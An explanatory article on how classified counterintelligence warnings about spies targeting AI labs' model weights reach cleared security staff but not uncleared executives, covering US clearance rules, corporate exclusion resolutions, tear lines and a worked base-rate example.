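# Need-to-know conflicts between cleared security teams and uncleared leaders of AI companies

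## What is a cleared security team, and why might it know more than the CEO?

A cleared security team is the group of employees in a private company who hold government security clearances and can receive classified information from government agencies, which their chief executive often cannot. Defense contractors have had such teams for decades. AI companies have begun to have them more recently, because US officials believe that foreign intelligence services want their models.

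In a hypothetical case, an AI company's head of security and an analyst who looks for insider threats both hold Top Secret clearances. In a room built for classified conversations, an FBI agent tells them that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer who works on the company's largest model, and forbids them to repeat it. That afternoon they ask the CEO to cut the engineer's access to the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. The CEO, who has no clearance, asks why, and they answer that they cannot tell her. The engineer has a clean record, runs a project due in three weeks and might well sue. The CEO can trust two subordinates on a matter she cannot examine, or she can refuse them and perhaps let the model be stolen.

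### Who may know a secret

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law because its disclosure could damage national security. The US system has three levels, which President Obama restated in Executive Order 13526 in 2009. Officials mark information Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

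A clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible to see information up to one of those levels. Investigators look into the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and much else, and an agency then decides. A company can nominate an employee for a clearance but cannot grant one. The employee also signs a nondisclosure agreement, promising to share classified information only with people the government has authorized to receive it. An employee who breaks that promise can lose the clearance and the job, and can be prosecuted.

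Under that definition, a clearance only makes a person eligible for access. Someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot browse Top Secret files at will. Somebody must also find that the person has a need-to-know, meaning that he or she needs the particular information for an authorized task. Under the 2009 order, the task must serve a function of government. Running a company is not such a function, so wanting the information for that purpose does not give a CEO a need-to-know.

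Agencies further restrict some secrets by placing them in compartments. Sensitive compartmented information mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programs protect things such as unusually sensitive weapons projects. For each compartment, an agency keeps a list of named people, briefs them individually and has them sign another agreement. Someone who is not on the list has no right to see the contents, even with a Top Secret clearance.

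These tests don't consider a person's rank in a company. Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but no corporate post gives that access. The CEO in the invented scene can fire her head of security, but she can't order him to tell her what the agent said. Companies that do classified work must have certain senior people cleared, and their boards can formally exclude other directors from access. Even in those companies, an executive's access depends on a government finding about that executive.

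### Why agencies hold intelligence that companies lack

AI companies have reason to expect spies, because training a leading model costs enormous sums and takes scarce talent, and the result is a file that a thief can copy. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series Situational Awareness that a rival state could match that investment by stealing the file. He thought the theft of that year's models would matter little, but that theft would become dangerous once models could do AI research, because a thief could then use the stolen copy to build better ones. A thief could also remove any safety measures the developer had added.

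Aschenbrenner worried at least as much about what he called algorithmic secrets, the technical methods that make training efficient. Engineers know these methods and can reveal them in conversation. By his account, thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, although probably only dozens needed the key details of any given breakthrough. His description of lab security is two years old, and he was arguing for a much larger government role, so it is poor evidence about labs today. His point about engineers holds up better, because encrypting a company's files does not protect what its engineers remember.

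US agencies now make a similar assessment in public. On 8 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, said that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting [AI labs'] models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

How much a company can learn about such threats by itself depends on the threat. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains its own model on the answers. The queries pass through the developer's servers, so the developer may well notice them before any agency does. A recruited engineer is much harder to detect, because he logs in with his own password and opens files that his job requires. The best evidence against him is probably abroad, in a message between his handlers or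 in what an informant remembers, and a company has no lawful way to get either. Intelligence agencies exist to collect such evidence, and they can also draw on allied services and compare cases across many firms.

Aschenbrenner went further and claimed that only government has the know-how to stop a determined state. He cited one unnamed security expert, who thought that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. Aschenbrenner also conceded that the government's record is imperfect, and his list of successful state hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. Still, a company can want warnings from agencies without believing they are better at security, as long as it believes they see things it cannot.

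Agencies keep such warnings narrow mainly to protect their sources. If the foreign intelligence service learns that somebody has exposed its engineer, it will try to find out how, and it may then arrest an informant or stop using a monitored phone line. Each extra person who knows the reason for a warning adds to that risk. Telling a CEO is particularly risky because she regularly talks to investors, lawyers, directors and foreign customers.

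Sometimes the CEO is also close to the person under suspicion. In the autumn of 2026, newspapers reported that intelligence officials had briefed President Trump on a businesswoman, allegedly a Chinese spy, who was close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia denied the allegations and said that if the US government believed any person to be a threat to American industry, "it would let us know"; the Chinese government called talk of spying on Nvidia groundless (Phifer, *Nvidia CEO called in by lawmakers over ties to alleged Chinese spy*, 2026). Huang told lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy (Scripps News, *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, 2026). He also told senators that officials had never warned him she might have ties to Chinese intelligence (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported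 affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*, 2026).

The allegation about the woman is unproven. But if the press accounts of the briefing and Huang's testimony are both right, the government suspected someone close to the head of a crucial company and did not tell him. In that case, Nvidia seems to have been wrong to be confident that it would hear of any threat. A cleared team inside a company in that position would have had to protect the company from a friend of its chief executive without telling him.

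### What the government has promised AI companies

Until recently, no standing arrangement was designed to give AI companies this kind of help. President Trump ordered one on 5 June 2026, in section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" and help them secure the country's most advanced AI. The officials were to work through the NSA's AI Security Center.

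The partnerships themselves are mandatory for the agencies. Their contents are optional. The memorandum has a list of things that they "may include":

- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers probe a system for weaknesses;
- help with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centers;
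- technical support like that which defense suppliers already get.

An agency could therefore comply by running exercises, without ever passing on a warning about a spy. The public text also has no provision for clearing a company's executives, and it gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Trump promised a classified annex within 90 days, which may fill some of these gaps, but an uncleared executive would have no way to find out whether it does.

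Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, stresses that participation is voluntary. That is formally true, but in the same memorandum Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. The firm reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year on grounds that include threat intelligence sharing, so a company on bad terms with the government could keep receiving warnings only as long as an official kept renewing its exception.

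The NSA at least had existing relationships to build on. Its AI Security Center sits inside a larger NSA unit that already works with defense contractors and industry, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

By 3 October, the agencies had publicly delivered little that anyone labelled as section 4(c). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in a voluntary program for testing models, but did not say which companies had joined. That program comes from a separate executive order. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA warned that China-based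 companies were distilling American models. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) adds that the agencies accused six firms and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. The warning was threat intelligence on the danger that section 4(c) singles out, but it was public, so any CEO could read it.

On 4 October, one day after the deadline, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it together (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). This gives one of the officials responsible for section 4(c) a wider coordinating job, but it falls short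 of a finished partnership.

The clearest evidence of close contact concerns encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that from the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The talks stayed secret for months.

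*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three companies had paused the research and that the NSA was considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Reuters could not establish whether this would be a formal requirement or how anyone would enforce it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. If the NSA adopts the rule and classifies the results, some researchers will do work that their own managers may not be allowed to see.

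In its statement of 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was collaborating with the labs. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) describes the statement as an apparent response to the encryption stories. The quoted passages do not name any partner company or mention the memorandum.

So some form of partnership clearly exists, but no agency appears to have announced one under section 4(c), by the deadline or since. The public does not know whether any AI company's cleared team has received a classified warning about a spy. The lack of public information is weak evidence either way, given how long the encryption talks stayed hidden.

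### Three situations, and what is at stake

When people talk about "the uncleared CEO", they often treat at least three problems as a single one, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some leaders have **no clearance**, like the CEO in the invented scene above. She is ineligible to hear the agent's information at any classification level. The agency might give her an unclassified version of the warning, or help the company vet the engineer by other means, but she still couldn't see the original report.

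**Leaders cleared but outside a compartment.** Suppose the same CEO obtained a Top Secret clearance last year. The tip about the engineer came from an informant inside the foreign service, so the agency put it in a compartment and admitted only the two security employees. For this secret, she is in the same position as an uncleared leader. Her clearance may even make things worse, because she and her board could reasonably assume that she now hears everything important.

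**Leaders can know about a threat when their security staff do not.** In this case, the agency briefs only the CEO, perhaps because it suspects someone on the security team. She has to order changes that she cannot explain to the people who must carry them out, and they keep preparing for the wrong threat. The encryption pause may have looked similar to many employees, though it is not public who inside the labs knew the reason.

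In any of these situations, somebody has to act on a reason that a colleague is not allowed to hear. This raises questions about decisions, accountability and loyalty. Can a leader choose well when she can neither read the evidence nor question the people who have? If the company cuts off the engineer's access and he turns out to be innocent, or keeps him and loses the model, who answers for it to the directors, the shareholders or a court, and with what evidence? And whose instructions should the head of security follow when the agency and the company disagree? The agency may want the engineer left in place for a few months so that it can watch whom he meets, while the company wants him away from the weights today. The head of security works for the company, but he holds his clearance at the government's discretion.

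## Who in a company must be cleared, and who can be shut out?

The uncleared CEO in the invented scene would be unusual at a defense contractor. A company that does classified work for the US government must have a cleared person at the top, whose duties include acting on classified threat reports. So the common premise that AI companies have uncleared leaders is true of only some leaders, depending largely on which legal entity the government has cleared.

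The rule is the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Five federal agencies enforce it on the contractors they oversee. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this for the Pentagon and, by agreement, for other agencies.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. Under *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it to meet a government requirement that involves access to classified information. The company must be organized under US law, located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It must not be under so much foreign control that clearing it would be contrary to the national interest.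 Permission to store classified material on its premises is a separate decision.

DCSA receives nearly 2,300 facility clearance sponsorships a year and rejects half of them, according to *The Facility Clearance Process* (DCSA, 2024). It also rejects more than 70% of the document packages companies submit. Since it still issues about 1,200 clearances a year, companies presumably correct and resubmit most of the rejected packages.

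An AI company that mainly wants warnings about spies will have difficulty getting sponsored for a facility clearance. DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2020) says that a company's employees must need access to classified information at the level requested, and that a contract requiring only background checks does not count. A lab with no classified work therefore can't get a facility clearance just to read the intelligence on its own engineers. The rule also covers research agreements, so a partnership of the kind Trump ordered in June 2026 might establish the need for access, if an agency chose to treat it that way.

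An agency may also terminate the clearance once the company no longer needs access, even if foreign spies are still just as interested in the company.

### The officials who must hold clearances

Every cleared company must fill three posts with people cleared to the level of its facility clearance. *§ 117.7 Procedures* describes their duties.

The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations and appoints the other two in writing. The official must stay "fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and cannot delegate accountability for them to a subordinate. Each year, the official certifies to the government that the company has inspected its own security and briefed its other key managers on the results. The official must also "make decisions based on classified threat reporting". For contractors, the government addresses the CEO's dilemma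 by clearing the person who makes the decisions.

The facility security officer supervises the day-to-day protection of classified information. The insider threat official sets up a program to gather and report signs that an employee may do harm. One person may hold both posts, and in a small firm that person may also be the senior management official.

These duties fit a weapons contractor better than an AI company. Part 117 defines an "insider" as a cleared employee. The engineer in the invented scene works on a commercial model and has no clearance, so he falls outside the program the rule requires, though the company is free to watch him anyway. The senior management official has to consider the damage from losing classified information, but the weights of a commercial model are not normally classified. The rule also ties need-to-know to "the fulfillment of a classified contract or program".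 A cleared CEO might therefore be entitled to a report about a threat to her Pentagon contract but have no clear claim to one about a threat to her most valuable product, and a compartment could keep her from either report.

Beyond the three required posts, a company must list as key management personnel anyone who holds a majority interest in it or has "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide issues" affecting its management or its classified work. The agency can require each of these people to hold a clearance or let the company formally exclude them.

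DCSA's 2020 handbook states that the chair of the board "must always be cleared", although the regulation's sections on key personnel do not mention the chair. DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) also lists the chair in its table of required clearances, and the 2024 slides cite a Defense Department manual for the requirement. The requirement may reflect the chair's powers, since the 2020 handbook says the chair recruits and hires the CEO and makes the final decision when the board is deadlocked.

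| Position | Clearance required? | Can the company shut the person out? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official, usually the CEO or president | Yes | Only temporarily, while a clearance is pending |
| Facility security officer | Yes | No |
| Insider threat official | Yes | No |
| Chair of the board | Yes, in DCSA's guidance | Only temporarily, while a clearance is pending |
| Other directors | Usually not; a majority if the board has no chair | Usually |
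| Treasurer, secretary, vice presidents | Only if their duties require access | Usually |
| Parent company | The agency decides | Yes, with the agency's agreement |

A cleared company's new CEO may start work before the government has finished investigating her. The board must record that she will have no access to classified information in the meantime, and another cleared employee must be able to carry out her security duties. During that time, even an ordinary contractor has an uncleared CEO and a subordinate who reads the threat reports in her place. Section 117.9 sets no fixed limit on how long this temporary exclusion can last, although the agency may give guidance.

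### What an exclusion resolution says

To exclude someone permanently, the board passes an exclusion resolution and sends a copy to the government. Section 117.7 prescribes the resolution's wording, which has four parts.

First, the board tells the government that the named person "will not require" access to classified information. Whether that is plausible depends on the person's job. It is plausible for a director who chairs the pay committee, but would be hard to claim about a CEO who decides how to respond to spies. Second, the board says the person "will not have" access. If a security officer later briefs an excluded director in confidence, he makes the board's statement false and breaks his own nondisclosure agreement.

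The third part is that the company can exclude the person "effectively and formally". The resolution itself makes the exclusion formal. "Effectively" presumably means that the exclusion has to work in practice, so that the director doesn't learn the secret from a budget paper or in a meeting.

Last, the person must not hold a position "that would enable them to adversely affect" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. This is stricter than the template in the 2020 handbook, which predates the current rule. In that template, the board resolved that the excluded people "shall not affect adversely" those policies, which is a promise about their behavior and not about their power. A founder who controls most of the votes could keep that promise and still have the power to interfere, so the board could not truthfully say he meets the current requirement. DCSA may not apply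 the requirement so literally, but read literally, it makes such a founder a poor candidate for exclusion.

The standard wording for a temporary exclusion has to leave this last part out, because an incoming CEO has the power in question.

Under the rule, a board can also exclude a director from Top Secret information only, or from Secret and above, and leave her access to the rest. Two directors of the same company may therefore both hold clearances and still be unable to discuss the same report. The prescribed wording does not take away an excluded director's other powers, such as voting on the security budget or on whether to replace the CEO.

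### How a subsidiary can shut out its parent

A whole company can be excluded in much the same way. The government processes a parent and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a facility clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. If it decides that the parent doesn't need one, the parent must be excluded. This requires two resolutions, and DCSA's 2020 handbook has templates for both.

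The parent's board resolves that the company and "its officers and directors, as such" do not need and will not receive any of the secrets the subsidiary holds. It then gives the subsidiary "full authority to act completely independent" of the parent in everything related to classified contracts, including the protection of secrets. The template's stated purpose is to spare the parent from the clearance process. In exchange, the parent agrees to report changes anywhere in the corporate structure that might affect the subsidiary's clearance.

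The subsidiary's board passes a matching resolution. In it, the board acknowledges the parent's resolution and declares that officials of the parent, and of any company in between, "shall not have access". The handbook illustrates the process with a chain of five companies in which only the bottom one holds a clearance.

The words "as such" seem to exclude the parent's officers only in that capacity, so an officer who also runs the subsidiary could presumably hold a clearance in that second role. But the group doesn't have to give anyone both roles. An AI company could put its government work into a subsidiary, clear the subsidiary's president and chair, and lawfully leave its own CEO and entire board without clearances.

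A cleared subsidiary might work well for the classified contracts but badly for protecting the models, because its delegated independence covers only matters related to those contracts. The researchers, training clusters and weights would most likely stay with the parent, where the subsidiary's cleared staff have no authority. If an FBI agent warned the cleared staff about one of the parent's engineers, they would have to persuade the parent's executives to act without being able to tell them why.

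### Clearances without a facility clearance

Individuals can be cleared in ways that bypass most of this structure. One way is open to companies that run critical infrastructure, which a related part of the Code of Federal Regulations defines as systems so vital that their destruction would have a debilitating impact on the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. Its examples are banks and power plants.

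*§ 117.22 DHS CCIPP* (2020) covers the Department of Homeland Security's classified critical infrastructure protection program. The Secretary of Homeland Security may decide who in participating companies is eligible for a clearance and may share classified information with them to improve cybersecurity. The department takes on responsibilities similar to those of a facility security officer. The company names a point of contact, who tracks its cleared employees and reports on them to the department.

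The general requirements for a facility clearance do not apply to this program, and section 117.22 does not require a cleared senior management official. A bank's head of cybersecurity can therefore receive classified warnings while the bank's CEO has no clearance. Of all the arrangements in Part 117, this one is closest to the invented scene. The program could also clear a CEO, since the Secretary chooses the individuals. But approval under it does not count as a facility clearance, and other agencies do not have to treat it as one.

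It is unclear whether a company that trains AI models qualifies. The list of critical infrastructure sectors comes from a presidential directive of February 2013, which wasn't written with such companies in mind, so the answer would depend largely on how the department interprets the list.

A second, simpler way is for an agency to share the information directly. Part 117 does not limit the power of executive agencies to give classified information under their control "to any individual designated by them", and the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018) repeats the point for the military. Such access happens outside the contractor program, under the executive orders on classified information, so an agency that wants a CEO to read a particular report does not have to wait for her company to get a facility clearance. If the agency leaves her out, the contractor rule is a weak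 justification. The agency more likely wants to protect a source, doubts her discretion or hasn't considered telling her.

### What is public about the AI companies

There is firm evidence that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, received a facility clearance. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the company's challenge to the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recorded as undisputed that DCSA had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process. At the time, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the restrictions that later set off the dispute.

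Under the rule, a company with that clearance must have a senior management official, a facility security officer and an insider threat official who are cleared to Top Secret. Under DCSA's guidance, it also needs a cleared chair or, if it has no chair, a cleared majority of directors. So some of Anthropic's leaders are almost certainly cleared.

It is harder to say which leaders are cleared, because the court's account of the clearance does not name anyone. The order uses "Anthropic" to mean the main company, which suggests that the main company holds the clearance rather than a subsidiary, but the judge had no reason to be precise on that point. Under DCSA's usual practice, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would be the senior management official, but neither the order nor the rule establishes that he holds a clearance.

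According to a 2026 Anthropic job notice, *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, the company has a facility security officer and handles clearances for Defense Department and intelligence contracts, including access to sensitive compartmented information. The job required an active Top Secret clearance, and the person hired would be the second to join the industrial security team since the program began. The notice does not give the number of cleared employees.

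The stated purpose of the clearances is to let Anthropic support classified government work. The people who guard the model weights may be a different group. Anthropic could have dozens of cleared engineers on intelligence contracts but no cleared staff watching its training clusters for spies, or the reverse.

Anthropic's case also shows how fragile such access is. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The court held in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Had the order stood and ended the company's classified work, DCSA could have terminated its facility clearance for lack of need. Anthropic could then have lost its cleared channel for warnings about the theft of its model because of a dispute over how the military may use it.

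The rule alone doesn't establish who is cleared at OpenAI, Google or xAI. If one of them holds a facility clearance, some senior official of the cleared entity is cleared too. If it doesn't, individual employees may still have access through an agency or the Homeland Security program. A classified contract would show that some legal entity is cleared, but not whether its parent is. For instance, a Google unit could be cleared while the directors of Google's parent, Alphabet, are excluded. A former general or intelligence official on a company's board may have no current access.

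A company's silence about a facility clearance is weak evidence that it lacks one, because section 117.9 forbids contractors to use the clearance for advertising or promotion. The section does let them advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so job notices are a better guide than press releases, though they rarely include anything about executives.

### The citizenship requirement

With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get clearances. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as native-born citizens, but permanent residents do not qualify. A company's senior management official must also be a citizen except in exceptional circumstances. A company with a foreign chief executive would probably have to seek that exception or put its classified work in a subsidiary run by someone else.

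Part 117 allows one exception for foreign employees, called a limited access authorization. The government may grant it in rare cases, when a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. Many foreign AI researchers could fairly argue that their skills are unusual. But the authorization would not help them get warnings about spies, because it never covers Top Secret material or intelligence information of any kind. It also excludes anything the US government has not approved for release to the person's home country.

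AI companies recruit widely abroad. Anthropic's job notice for a clearance specialist includes the company's standard offer to sponsor visas, although a foreign applicant is very unlikely to have the active Top Secret clearance the company hopes for. The citizenship rule therefore divides teams in a way unrelated to expertise. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a particular training technique. The researcher best able to judge what a thief could do with it may be Canadian or Indian, and the cleared team may not share the report with her. The team can ask her a general question, but she may guess the reason for it.

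The rule may also strain relations inside the company. Everyone who knows about a suspected spy will be American, but many of the colleagues they watch will be foreign. A foreign engineer who loses access to the weights without explanation may well conclude that his nationality was the reason, and his manager may be unable to tell him otherwise.

The NSA has reportedly considered requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography research. If it goes ahead, the requirement could push foreign researchers out of work they now lead, though it is unclear how many people this would affect.

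A company cannot prepare for this by clearing every eligible citizen in advance. Under Part 117, contractors must keep clearance requests to the minimum their classified work requires and must not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A board that wanted its whole leadership cleared in case a warning came would first need a government requirement for those clearances.

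## How can leaders act on a warning they may not read?

Most of the people who would have to act on a warning about a spy in an AI company aren't allowed to read it. The head of security can often still tell them something useful, but the agency decides what he can share, so he should settle that with the agent before he leaves the briefing room.

### What a cleared employee may pass on

The CEO in the invented scene meets none of the conditions for access to classified information in President Obama's 2009 order, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office. Her board can't vote to give her access, because the information belongs to the government.

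The head of security has signed a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which requires him to ask an official before sharing anything if he is unsure whether it is classified. So he cannot make his own safe version of the warning by leaving out whatever seems sensitive to him.

The government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reprints the laws behind the agreement. Two of them, sections 793 and 798 of Title 18 of the US Code, set a prison term of up to ten years for willfully passing national defense information or communications intelligence to someone not entitled to it. A prosecutor would probably hesitate to charge a security chief who shared such information only with his own CEO, and only to stop a theft. The security chief is more likely to lose his clearance, and with it his job.

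The FBI agent may not be free to say more either. Under the 2009 order, an agency that collects intelligence can mark it so that nobody passes it on without that agency's permission. If the tip came from the CIA with that marking, the FBI must get the CIA's permission before briefing anyone else at the company.

Agencies can loosen these limits, most routinely with a tear line, a version of an intelligence report written at a lower classification, or unclassified, so that it can be shared more widely. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the rules. A tear line must give the substance of the original without identifying sources or methods, and its facts and judgments must be consistent with the original. An agency can omit information but can't make a firm judgment vague.

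Some of the directive's other rules would suit a worried CEO well:

- Agencies should answer a routine request for a tear line within seven days, and an urgent one within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to US critical infrastructure.
- The requester may suggest wording to suit a particular recipient.
- An agency that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. Agency heads can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.
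- If the agency later changes its mind about the source's credibility, it must tell the people who received the tear line.

But only intelligence agencies can use the request procedure, so a company has to persuade the FBI, which has an intelligence arm, to ask on its behalf. The directive also lists categories that agencies may leave out of tear lines, including counterintelligence information and sensitive compartmented information. A report that a foreign service has recruited an engineer is counterintelligence almost by definition. Agencies may still write a tear line about it, but they don't have to, even though this is the kind of warning an AI company most needs.

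A stricter rule in the directive requires agencies to issue unclassified tear lines with raw threat reports that identify specific Americans, domestic targets or methods of attack. The rule could be read to cover a plot to steal a model, but the surrounding text is mostly about terrorism, and an agency could reasonably argue that the rule doesn't apply to spying.

A second way is emergency disclosure. An agency head or a designated official may show classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible "to respond to an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland". FindLaw's *Emergency authority* reproduces the conditions from section 2001.52 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The official must disclose the absolute minimum to as few people as possible, have recipients sign a nondisclosure agreement and normally keep the documents in government custody. The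 official must also notify the agency that produced the information within 72 hours if the emergency permits, and within 30 days at the latest.

It is debatable whether the theft of model weights qualifies as an emergency that would allow disclosure to an uncleared CEO. A government that treats leading models as strategic assets could call stopping the theft a defense of the homeland. It would be harder to call it an emergency if the FBI has known about the suspected engineer for two months and wants to keep watching him. The agency makes that decision, so the head of security can't declare an emergency himself and then tell the CEO.

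The third way is a short-term read-in, where an agency briefs an executive on one matter under a temporary clearance. The FBI did this for scores of bank executives in the spring of 2013, during a long series of attacks on bank websites. Richard McFeely, a senior FBI official, told Reuters that May that the bureau had brought them into more than 40 field offices for a classified video conference about who was responsible. A read-in lets the CEO question the evidence, which a tear line can't do. But she then can't explain her decision to her directors, so the same conflict arises between her and the board.

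### One warning in three versions

Suppose the FBI's warning about the engineer exists in three forms. All the details are invented. The classified report reads:

> A source with direct access, reliable in the past, saw the engineer's name on a list kept by officers of a foreign intelligence service. The officers said he had agreed to copy the weights of the company's largest model before the end of the month. They pay him through a relative's firm.

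The tear line, which is unclassified, is shorter:

> A foreign intelligence service is probably trying to obtain the weights of the company's largest model through an employee with authorized access, possibly this month. The source is potentially credible.

And this is what the head of security tells the CEO if the agency approves nothing but a request for action:

> Take this engineer off the weights today. Don't tell him why.

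If the CEO could read the classified report, she could test the conclusion by checking whether the source heard the officers say that the engineer had agreed or inferred it from the list. Either could be wrong, because some intelligence officers boast to their superiors about recruits they don't have, and officers also keep lists of people they hope to recruit. She could ask the company's lawyers to look into the relative's firm, if the agency let her brief them. She would also know the deadline, so she could judge whether to move the engineer now or wait a week.

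The tear line leaves out the engineer's name, so she can't use it to act against him. But she knows what the thief wants and roughly when to expect an attempt, which is enough for measures that apply to everyone. She could require two people to approve any copy of the weights, limit how much data can leave the training cluster, and bring forward a review of who has access. She could defend all of these to her board as ordinary precautions.

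The instruction to remove an engineer's access gives the uncleared leader his name and almost nothing else. She can't tell whether the danger is theft, sabotage or blackmail, or whether a less drastic step would be enough. If the engineer asks for his access back in a month, she has no basis for an answer. Her decision comes down to how far she trusts her head of security, which she can judge only by his past record.

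A leader who receives both the tear line and the instruction can quickly work out the secret, even though neither document contains it. She learns from the tear line that an employee is working for a foreign service, and from the instruction which employee it is. An agency that approves the documents separately may in effect have told her the secret, so a careful agency will often hold one of them back.

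### When the instruction gives the secret away

Other people in the company can make the same kind of inference. Suppose an engineer who has run a project for a year loses his access three weeks before the project is due, a few hours after two members of the security team return from a meeting at the FBI. His manager doesn't know why, but within a day several colleagues will have a theory, and at least one of them will probably be right.

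If the engineer really is an agent, he will tell his handlers that he has lost his access, which will put the informant in danger. If he isn't, people around the company will still suspect that he is, and nobody will be able to deny it with authority.

This also creates a legal problem for the head of security. Even if he repeats nothing the agent told him, telling the CEO that she must act today and that he can't explain why reveals that the reason is classified and concerns this engineer. A strict official could treat that as a disclosure. The sensible precaution is to ask the agent which actions he may request, from whom, and in what words.

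A company can also make the action look less unusual. If it routinely rotates engineers out of roles with access to the model weights, or reviews everyone's access each month, an observer can infer much less from one more removal. This only works if the company already does these things regularly, because a first "routine review" the day after an FBI visit will not convince anyone. Some companies may prefer to agree on a list of responses with the agency in advance.

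### Warnings that arrive late or not at all

The discussion so far assumes that the warning reaches someone in the company. Official reviews suggest that this does not always happen, although most of them concern hackers rather than recruited employees.

In *Securing Cyber Assets* (August 2017), the National Infrastructure Advisory Council urged the government to set clear procedures for quickly declassifying cyber threat information and passing it to the companies that run critical infrastructure. The council, a panel of executives and local officials that advises the president, also asked for faster clearances and for enough secure rooms that cleared people in those companies could reach one within an hour of a major threat. The council was speaking partly for its own industries, which want more information from the government, but the one-hour target implies that a cleared executive could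 be too far from a secure room to learn of an attack in time.

In September 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed how agencies share information about cyber threats with industry. Six years after the council's advice, agencies and companies still reported limits on sharing classified or sensitive information as one of the problems.

In March 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's database of notifications to cyberattack victims was so incomplete and unreliable that the bureau couldn't tell whether it had notified every victim. Secrecy was only part of the problem, since poor record-keeping can also stop a warning.

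Cyber warnings are also easier to share. An agency can often reduce one to a list of suspicious internet addresses, which any technician can block without knowing where the list came from. A warning about an employee usually can't be reduced this way, because the name is both the sensitive part and the part leaders need.

### What a name is worth

A CEO can still reason about an instruction without seeing the warning behind it. The figures in the example below are invented because nobody publishes real ones.

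Suppose one engineer in 1,000 is a foreign agent, and agencies issue warnings that correctly name 80% of the agents and wrongly name 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 engineers, the agencies would name 80 of the 100 agents and 999 of the 99,900 innocent engineers. Only 80 of the 1,079 people named would be agents, so each would have about a 7.4% chance of being one.

The answer is much lower than the 80% or so that many people would guess, because there are so many innocent engineers that even a small error rate among them produces more names than the real agents do.

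A 7.4% chance that the engineer is an agent can still be worth acting on. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, and an agent left in place is certain to succeed, doing nothing has an expected cost of about $37 million. Moving the engineer to other work for $2 million is clearly worthwhile, but halting all training at a cost of $100 million would be justified only if the probability were at least 20%.

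The decision to reassign the engineer barely depends on the details. Reassignment makes sense if the probability that the engineer is an agent is above 0.4%. At these error rates, that holds as long as at least one engineer in about 20,000 is an agent. Reassignment is still well worth it if only half of the agents would manage the theft. A CEO doesn't need to read the report before taking this small, reversible step, because the report wouldn't change her decision.

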